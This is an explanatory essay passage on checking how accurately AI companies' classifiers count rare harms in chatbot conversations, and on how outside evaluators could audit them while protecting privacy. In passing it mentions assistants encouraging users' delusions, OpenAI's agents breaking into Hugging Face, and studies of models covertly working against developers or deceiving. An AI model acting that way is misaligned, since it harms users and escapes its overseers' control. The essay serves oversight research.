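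Some of the study's charts of work activities by occupation draw on about 40,000 users, so a cell needed 0.25% of them, or about 100 users, to appear. The charts show smaller cells as zero, so readers could mistake a withheld count for a true zero. The ranking of activities omits two occupational groups, farming and building maintenance, because none of their activities had enough users.

To check the labels, OpenAI's own annotators labeled messages from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. Chatterji and colleagues used 46 messages to choose prompts and models, and a separate 100 or 149 to measure agreement. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

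$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labelers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each used each label as often as before but assigned them at random. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Label | Messages | Kappa between two people | Kappa between the model and the most common human label |
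|---|---|---|---|
| Related to work or not | 149 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 149 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic, in broad groups | 149 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Specific work activity, from 332 | 100 | 0.37 | Not reported |
| General work activity | 100 | 0.36 | Not reported |
| Whether the user seemed satisfied | 149 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because the most common of three human labels is less erratic than any one person's and so is easier to agree with. This exaggerates the model's apparent advantage over people in the first three rows. A version of kappa for groups is 0.66 for the three people labeling messages as work or not, and 0.68 with the model added as a fourth labeler. That implies a kappa of roughly 0.70 between the model and an individual person, only slightly higher than between two people.

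Kappa is a better measure than plain accuracy for rare labels. The classifier that raises 250 false alarms in the running example is right 99.9% of the time, but its kappa is only 0.15. A check would find that low score only if it included enough conversations for the errors to show up. A sample of 149 would contain 0.015 true cases on average and most likely no false alarms.

Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were games and role-play, and concluded that companionship is a fairly small part of ChatGPT use. With the same mix, 149 messages would include, on average, about three about relationships and personal reflection and less than one involving games and role-play. The study also checked labels only for broader groups. The model labeled fewer messages as self-expression, the group containing both categories, than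 the annotators did. The true shares could therefore be higher, although it seems unlikely that the error is large enough to make companionship a leading use.

The annotators read the user's message and a model-written sentence about the earlier conversation, but not the assistant's reply, because replies are long and can require expert knowledge. That was reasonable for a study of what users want, but the same procedure could not check a label about encouraging delusions, because that label depends on the reply.

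The sample also left out people who had opted out of training, said they were under 18, deleted the conversation, or lost their accounts. These exclusions may have little effect on counts of recipes and essays, but they could greatly affect a study of people in crisis, who may be more likely to delete their conversations.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same main title, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It shows that a classifier can agree well with a human overall but be unreliable in one category. One author labeled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels. The model agreed with the author in sorting them into work, coursework and personal use, with a kappa of 0.82. A second classifier, for asking, doing and expressing, also agreed substantially with the author overall. But only 35% of its "expressing" labels were correct, and it found 78% of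 the conversations the author had put in that category. With those error rates, a published count of expressing conversations would be 2.2 times the true number (0.78 / 0.35).

### Questions that work on one dataset and fail on another

The Stanford, Oxford and METR groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot also tested their questions on WildChat and could revise them one last time before the full run. Some of the questions still gave misleading results on Claude traffic.

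The test could catch a question that Claude misunderstood in general, but not one that failed only on types of conversations that are common on Claude and rare on WildChat. By the time such a failure appeared, the group already had its results and had no practical way to run a better question. Anthropic is looking for ways to help outside researchers develop their questions in advance. It has not published accuracy figures for the WildChat tests, so readers cannot compare the questions that failed with those that worked.

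Anthropic withdrew one facet from Oxford's results, but even in that case it could only suspect that the prompt was misphrased. Confirming this would have required comparing the cluster descriptions with the conversations, which the research version of Clio does not allow.

How much such errors matter depends on what a group was counting. Stanford found that in nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. An error of a few percentage points would hardly change that finding.

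Oxford's study is more vulnerable to labeling errors because it used Claude to judge both how users felt and how Claude behaved, the two kinds of facet that Anthropic had not validated in 2024. Early results suggest that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. That may well be true, but if Claude tends to infer a happy user from a friendly reply, it would produce the same pattern of labels even if users' feelings did not differ. People could test this by labeling the users' messages with the replies hidden, but only in conversations they are allowed to read.

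### Comparing labels with another measurement

METR checked one of its labels without reading private conversations. In its study, METR asks Claude to estimate how long each coding task would have taken without AI, and compares that estimate with the time the task actually took. To check the estimates, METR tested Claude on tasks with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that Claude's estimates correlated with the known times, but does not say how strongly.

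Claude's time estimates could correlate perfectly with the actual times and still be far off. Suppose three tasks would take a developer one, two and four hours without help, and Claude estimates two, four and eight. The correlation is 1, but every estimate is double the actual time. If the developer finished the two-hour task in one hour with Claude's help, they worked twice as fast, but METR would calculate four times as fast.

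Comparisons between models are safer, since the doubling would affect the old and new models equally and cancel out. It would not cancel out if people gave newer models different kinds of tasks and Claude's estimates were less accurate for some kinds than for others. METR's early finding that newer models save more time is therefore better supported than any particular figure for the time saved.

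OpenAI ran a similar check on its weakest label, whether the user seemed satisfied. The model's kappa with the annotators was only 0.14, but the annotators hardly agreed among themselves, so Chatterji and colleagues compared the model's labels with about 60,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, again without reading anything. The model was 9.5 times as likely to label an interaction good as bad after a thumbs-up, and about equally likely to choose either label after a thumbs-down.

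The label clearly contains some information about satisfaction, but it would be a poor way to count dissatisfied users because 86% of the ratings were positive. Even if the model rarely mislabels happy users, there are so many of them that, by these figures, more than half of the interactions it labeled bad had received a thumbs-up. False alarms would probably be an even bigger problem in counting encouraged delusions, which are far rarer than dissatisfaction.

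Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers only with another set of automated labels, Claude's concern scores, and found a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. They treated Claude's scores as correct because those scores had a 0.84 correlation with human scores. That correlation is imperfect, so the comparison could identify only likely errors.

It still helped Anthropic find groups of conversations that its classifiers seemed to handle badly. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 60% of a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content.

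Averaging over clusters also hides rare errors. In the running example, Marta's cluster has 400 conversations and two true cases. A classifier that missed both would lower the cluster's flag rate by half a percentage point, and the correlation would hardly change.

### Two published rates of rare harms

Sharma and colleagues checked their labels for a rare harm more thoroughly than most. They estimated that 0.076% of Claude.ai conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1,499,397 they screened, had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the screening and selected the 110,233 conversations that seemed relevant. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated those on seven scales, from none to severe.

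To check the model's ratings, one person read 50 conversations in English and rated each on all seven scales, for 350 ratings. The conversations came from users who had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers included extra conversations that the model had rated severe. A random sample of 50 would most likely have included no severe case of reality distortion.

Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is of little help in checking a published rate of severe cases, because a moderate conversation rated severe counts as agreement. Suppose moderate cases are five times as common as severe ones, and the model finds every severe case but also rates one in ten moderate cases as severe. All its ratings would be within one level, but the severe rate would be 50% too high.

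Sharma and colleagues report accuracy for each scale but not for the 1,140 conversations that the model rated severe, so readers cannot tell how many of those a person would also call severe. A false-positive rate of about 1% among the screened conversations would be enough to produce all of them. Even if the person checking 50 conversations had found no false positives, the rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three.

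The screening model could cause the opposite error. The researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations with user ratings and found that the screener discarded 12% of those that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it missed severe reality distortion at the same rate, the estimate of 0.076% would rise to about 0.086%. However, both are Claude models, and a case that both missed would not count as an error.

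The conversations used for these checks also differ from ordinary traffic. The screener passed about 22% of the conversations with user ratings, but 7% of the random sample. People may be more likely to rate personal or upsetting conversations, and error rates measured on rated conversations might not hold for the rest.

Sharma and colleagues also counted conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened already:

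| Apparent harm | Share of conversations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The user adopted a distorted belief and acted on it | 0.048% | 0.045% to 0.052% |
| The user took an action on the assistant's advice and regretted it | 0.018% | 0.016% to 0.021% |

The intervals cover only sampling error. The researchers adjusted the prompts for these labels until the model's labels matched their own on a handful of real examples. Because those examples were used to build the classifier, agreement on them is not an independent test of it.

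The researchers argue that a few confirmed examples still give reasonable assurance of a low false-positive rate, since a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many when they searched the larger dataset. This argument holds for a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of conversations, but a false-positive rate of 0.018% would be enough to produce every case in the second row. At that rate, a search of 5,000 conversations would produce about one false alarm.

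They consider both rates likely lower bounds, because a user who regrets following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. That is a good reason to think some harm goes uncounted, but some counted conversations may still be false alarms. Which error is larger can't be determined from the published checks.

OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis come with stronger warnings and less evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

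| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The columns are not always comparable. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The figures are also rounded, so 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range.

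OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on such low numbers. In a footnote, it explains that its system has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, just as a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania in messages is about the same rate, 0.01%. But OpenAI does not publish the system's precision or recall, or state whether it corrected the figures for false positives. A system that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 could produce the 0.01% estimate without detecting any real cases.

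The announcement does describe a human review in which psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 of the models' replies to difficult conversations about mental health. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. These ratings measure how well the models responded, so they are not evidence of how accurately OpenAI's system finds people in crisis among ordinary users.

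They also do not confirm OpenAI's estimate that undesired replies about mental health fell by 65% in real traffic. The baseline for that estimate was an August version of GPT-5, not GPT-4o, and it covers ordinary traffic instead of conversations chosen for their difficulty.

The clinicians in the review agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. If they considered about half of the replies acceptable, that would be a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Judging whether an assistant encouraged a delusion is a similar task, so two experts reading the same 272 flagged conversations in the running example might not agree on how many were true cases.

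### The checks side by side

In this table, the last column considers whether a check could support a published rate of about 1 in 10,000.

| Study | What people or models checked | Result | Enough for a rare behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, summaries and concern scores | Staff read 200 real conversations, half of them flagged | 96% of summaries accurate; correlation of 0.84 for concern | No: too few conversations, and no error rate for any behavior |
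| Tamkin and colleagues, clusters | Staff reviewed 5,904 assignments | About 3% doubtful | No: tested topics, not behavior |
| Tamkin and colleagues, synthetic conversations | 19,476 ordinary and 19,488 harmful conversations with known topics | 94% and 84% accurate | No: every topic was common |
| Tamkin and colleagues, safety classifiers | Claude's concern scores, averaged by cluster | Correlation of 0.71 | No: no human labels, and averages hide rare errors |
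| Anthropic, 2026 pilot | Outside researchers tested questions on WildChat | No accuracy figures; some questions later misled | No |
| METR, in the 2026 pilot | Known completion times from a developer study | Correlated; strength not reported | Not applicable: measured time, not a behavior |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Annotators labeled 100 or 149 WildChat messages per label | Kappa from 0.14 to 0.83 where reported against the most common human label | No: too few messages, and annotators did not see replies |
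| *How People Use ChatGPT*, four countries | One author labeled 194 conversations | Kappa of 0.82 for type of use; precision of 35% for "expressing" | No: too few conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues, severity ratings | One person read 50 conversations, with extra severe cases | 74% exact agreement; 96% within one level | Only partly: included severe cases, but gave no precision for them |
| Sharma and colleagues, screening | A larger Claude model rated 5,000 conversations | Screener discarded 12% of moderate or severe cases | Only partly: measured missed cases, but against another model |
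| OpenAI, signs of crisis | Clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies, not the crisis labels | No precision or recall published | No |

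## Ways to audit a classifier while protecting conversations

Any label audit requires someone to read conversations, but a company can choose who reads them, whose conversations are included, and what the readers can share afterward. Those choices determine which of the classifier's errors the audit can measure.

### A small team that publishes only totals

The most direct audit uses a few authorized reviewers, who read conversations on locked-down computers and release only totals. Take the classifier that flagged 272 of the 250,000 conversations in the running example. The reviewers would read all 272 and give each unflagged conversation a 0.4% chance of selection, which adds about 1,000. At two minutes each, the reading would take about 42 hours and would probably produce a table like this:

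| | Behavior present | Behavior absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 250 |
| Not flagged, but selected | 0 | 1,000 |

The top row gives the precision, which is 8.1%, and the false-positive rate. The bottom row is too small to reveal much about recall.

The company can publish this table with very little loss of privacy for users. Each audited conversation falls into exactly one cell, so if each audited user contributes one conversation, removing a user changes one cell by 1. At ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to each cell. The company might publish 23, 248, −1 and 1,002, and a reader would calculate a precision of 8.5%. Even at ε = 0.1, where the standard deviation is about 14, the calculated precision would nearly always be below 20%, so readers would still learn that most of the flags were wrong. If one person could have ten conversations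 in the audit, the team would have to either read only one of them or add ten times as much noise.

Noise distorts the estimate of missed cases more. Each unflagged conversation the team reads represents 250 in the sample, so an error of 1.4 in the bottom left cell becomes an error of about 350 cases. The team could instead read the 1,000 unflagged conversations that the classifier scored as most suspicious. Each would represent only itself, so the error would stay at 1.4. But this method finds only missed cases that the classifier scored as relatively suspicious. If the classifier took Marta's conversation for an ordinary chat about street lighting, nobody on the team would read it.

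The main intrusion on privacy comes from reviewers reading conversations, which adding noise to the published table does not reduce. The noise limits what an outsider could learn about Marta from the table, but a reviewer who opened her conversation would know what she asked about the lights outside her flat. The team also reads every flagged conversation but only 1 in 250 unflagged ones, so people in crisis and people the classifier mistook for them are the most likely to have a stranger read their chats.

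A company can limit the harm by removing names, hiding accounts and logging every conversation that a reviewer opens. It could also show reviewers only the passage that triggered the flag, but that might make their labels worse, since a remark about coded streetlights can look like a joke without the 10 messages before it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which METR assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organization, and limits who knows what. This also reduces the risk from dishonest insiders. METR wrote these rules for proprietary information and unreleased models, but a review team could apply them to transcripts.

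Users have to trust the reviewers, and everyone else has to trust the company, which hires the reviewers, draws the sample and adds up the results. If the company disliked its first results, it could quietly draw another sample. To prevent this, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list of conversations and labels, and then let an outsider supply the random numbers that select the sample. Any later change to the list would change the fingerprint. These steps would not help if the company had originally left conversations off the list.

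Anthropic already has people who could do the reading, since a small group of its staff can open flagged conversations in safety runs.

### Conversations from people who agree

Reading conversations is less intrusive when users have agreed to it. A company can ask users for permission, or users can give copies of their conversations directly to a researcher. The researcher then doesn't depend on the company for access, but does have to trust that donors haven't edited their conversations or picked only the strangest ones.

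For METR's part of the 2026 pilot, Anthropic sampled conversations with its coding tool, Claude Code, only from consumers who had opted in to letting the company use their data to improve its models. Agreeing to that use does not necessarily mean agreeing to let an auditor read the conversations.

The main weakness is selection bias. Suppose the classifier runs on 2.5 million conversations and flags 2,725, of which 225 are true cases and 2,500 are false alarms. Many of the false alarms come from novelists, who are happy to donate, so users donate 20% of the false alarms. They donate only 4% of the true cases, because people who believe that someone is watching them are more reluctant. Feedback could produce the opposite bias if users rate 4% of the true cases, because those conversations upset them, but only 1% of the false alarms.

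| Conversations read | True cases | False alarms | Precision | Implied true cases among 2,725 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged | 225 | 2,500 | 8.3% | 225 |
| Donated | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 48 |
| Rated by users | 9 | 25 | 26% | 721 |

In the second row the classifier looks almost useless, and in the third it looks three times better than it is. The company can't correct either figure by reweighting. It knows that 509 of the 2,725 flagged conversations were donated, but it would have to read the rest to learn that true cases were less likely to be donated.

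A company can use donated conversations to estimate recall roughly if they include enough true cases, but collecting those would take a long time. If users donated 4% of true cases, the company would need about 25 million conversations to get 100 of them. Even then, the estimate would only describe people who are willing to share, and they may talk about their beliefs more openly than others do, which would make their cases easier for a classifier to catch.

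Sharma and colleagues accepted some of this bias when they checked their severity labels on conversations that users had rated. That is a sensible compromise for a first look at a label, but a poor basis for correcting a published rate.

### Invented cases with known answers

Seeding measures recall without relying on private conversations. The company adds invented transcripts to the data, runs the classifier, and checks how many of them it flags. Mehta planted markers in a similar way to test for privacy leaks.

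Suppose an outside psychiatrist writes 200 conversations in which an assistant encourages a delusion, and the classifier flags 180. Its recall on these cases is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. To measure recall that precisely on real traffic, reviewers would have to search roughly two million conversations to find about 200 true cases.

That 90% applies only to the kinds of cases the psychiatrist thought of. If a third of real cases are of some other kind, and the classifier catches only 30% of those, its recall on real traffic is 70%. The psychiatrist could easily have left out cases like Marta's, because she starts with other subjects and never mentions surveillance or a special mission.

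Every seeded case contains the behavior, so an auditor can't use them to measure the false-positive rate on real traffic. Adding harmless invented conversations doesn't solve this. The psychiatrist could write 10,000 and see no false positives only because none involved a novelist whose character decodes streetlights. Public conversations, such as those in WildChat, are more varied and anyone may read them, but questions that worked on WildChat sometimes failed on Claude's traffic.

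An outsider with an ordinary account could not run the test alone, because the behavior is in the assistant's reply, and the assistant may respond sensibly when a tester pretends to have a delusion. The company has to insert finished transcripts and tag them so that it can remove them from the published count, since 200 seeded cases would far outnumber 25 real ones. It also has to report the classifier's flags honestly. The outsider can keep the transcripts secret until the day of the test so that the company can't tune the classifier to them.

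Seeding works best for detecting when a classifier is failing. A company can run the same hidden cases after every change, and a fall from 180 flags to 120 would be hard to dismiss. Even 20 seeded defects would probably have shown that the coffee company's quality check, which flagged nothing, wasn't working.

### Approved code on conversations nobody sees

Outside auditors can use a clean room or secure hardware to compute results from conversations they never see. The auditor submits a program, the company approves it, and the auditor receives only the permitted totals. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use by occupation used a clean room, and Google's analysis of Recorder transcripts uses secure hardware whose software outsiders can check, though neither was an audit of this kind.

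An auditor could use such a system to confirm, without trusting the company's arithmetic, that the company ran the classifier it described on the whole sample and got 272 flags. But 250 of those flags would still be false alarms, and the auditor's program could not identify them. The program could run a second classifier on the same conversations, but different models share many of their mistakes, so someone would still have to read the conversations to get true labels.

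The two approaches work well together. A reviewer could read conversations inside the protected environment and label each one, and the system would release only the four noisy totals. Outsiders could then check how the system drew the sample and counted the labels, though they would still have to trust the reviewer's judgment.

Approved programs can also leak private information. A program that counts flagged users in Norwich who mention streetlights might return 1, which would expose Marta. The system therefore needs to add noise to results or require a minimum group size, even for auditors. If the company alone approves programs, it can reject one because the answer might be embarrassing.

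Anthropic's 2026 pilot resembled a clean room in which outsiders supplied questions instead of code. The raw data and computation stayed on Anthropic's servers, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed each study's questions before the final run. Anthropic could object to what the researchers wrote only if it compromised user privacy, would help people break Anthropic's rules, revealed the company's confidential information, or was inaccurate. It requested some corrections to descriptions of how Clio works, but the researchers were free to publish inconvenient findings. These are good terms for independent research, but they did not allow anyone to check whether a label was right.

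A newer Anthropic product lets businesses keep their Claude logs in their own storage, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic runs the systems that look for misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Customers can also choose fully automated review. If no one at Anthropic reads the logs, the customer's own staff seem best placed to compare a flag with the conversation behind it. A bank could measure precision on its own traffic this way, but the result might not hold for other customers' traffic.

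### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, two AI companies promised outsiders access much closer to a staff member's. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

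Anthropic's program began in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

Six people could do the 42 hours of reading in the running example in about a day. But Reuters also reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives the same account. CNA's shorter report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data only among the things that Anthropic may redact from METR's publications, which would suggest that METR can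 see it. The Reuters and Clubic reports are probably right, since they describe limits on access and limits on publication separately. None of the three defines "customer data", but the term would naturally include conversations like Marta's.

On that reading, METR can't measure any of the classifier's error rates on real traffic. It could still learn a lot by examining the classifier's instructions, asking staff how they chose them, and looking for the results of any internal audit. If Anthropic had found a precision of 8% and published the uncorrected rate anyway, an evaluator with this kind of access might well discover that.

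In November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promises access to resources such as model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. The list doesn't include user conversations, although the training data may contain some from users who allow it.

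The assessments also have other aims. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, focuses on models during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation. This review is the closest of the projects to a classifier audit, but it covers OpenAI's tests rather than its counts of harm among users.

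Critics consider this far less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team and chooses which staff they may talk to.

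Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This term would be valuable in a label audit because an evaluator who was not allowed to open flagged conversations could at least tell readers that nobody outside the company had checked the published rate.

Evaluators given access to conversations might still not read them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI agents' analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Evaluators would do better to read 272 conversations themselves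 than to have a model sort 250,000, because relying on a model would leave them with the same problem as the company whose classifier they were checking.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they should hold no equity in it and not depend on it financially or operationally. However, the first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. It also reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

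### How much outsiders should be able to read

One argument against letting more people read conversations is that it could weaken users' trust. Anthropic writes that expanding research access "must not undermine our users' privacy" because exposing private information can seriously harm people. Businesses also care about who holds their data. The chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, an American bank that helped shape Anthropic's new safeguards, told Help Net Security that keeping its logs under its own control lets the bank meet its obligations to customers, employees and regulators.

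The law also treats transcripts differently from totals. Anthropic checks its data releases against three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which advises on EU privacy law. The data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, be possible to match to information about the same person elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. A large cluster can meet all three criteria. Marta's transcript would probably fail the first, because few other people in Norwich are likely to have asked a chatbot to decode the lights outside their flat. A company that lets an outsider read her transcript is sharing personal data and needs a legal basis.

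Evaluators could also misuse what they see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes negotiations in which the companies worried mainly that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work. That might also protect transcripts, but it would let the company see what the evaluators were looking for.

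People who favor wider access argue that nobody can verify a safety claim if the company controls all the evidence. In his September essay, Amodei made a similar point about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). When Anthropic announced the results of its pilot, it also argued that AI companies' analyses often address questions the companies chose, and that real oversight requires outsiders to ask their own.

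For a label audit, letting reviewers read the flagged conversations seems justified. The 272 flagged conversations are about one in 900 of the sample, and reading them would show that the published rate was 11 times too high. Reviewers can log each conversation they open, and the company can tell users in advance that flagged conversations may be read. General access is harder to defend because an evaluator looking for problems that nobody has named would have no flags to work from and could justify opening almost any conversation.

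In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation on the most advanced AI systems, and one of its five elements would require embedded evaluators. Such a law could specify whether evaluators may read samples of user conversations and who draws the samples. Under the current voluntary agreements, the companies can deny evaluators access to those conversations.
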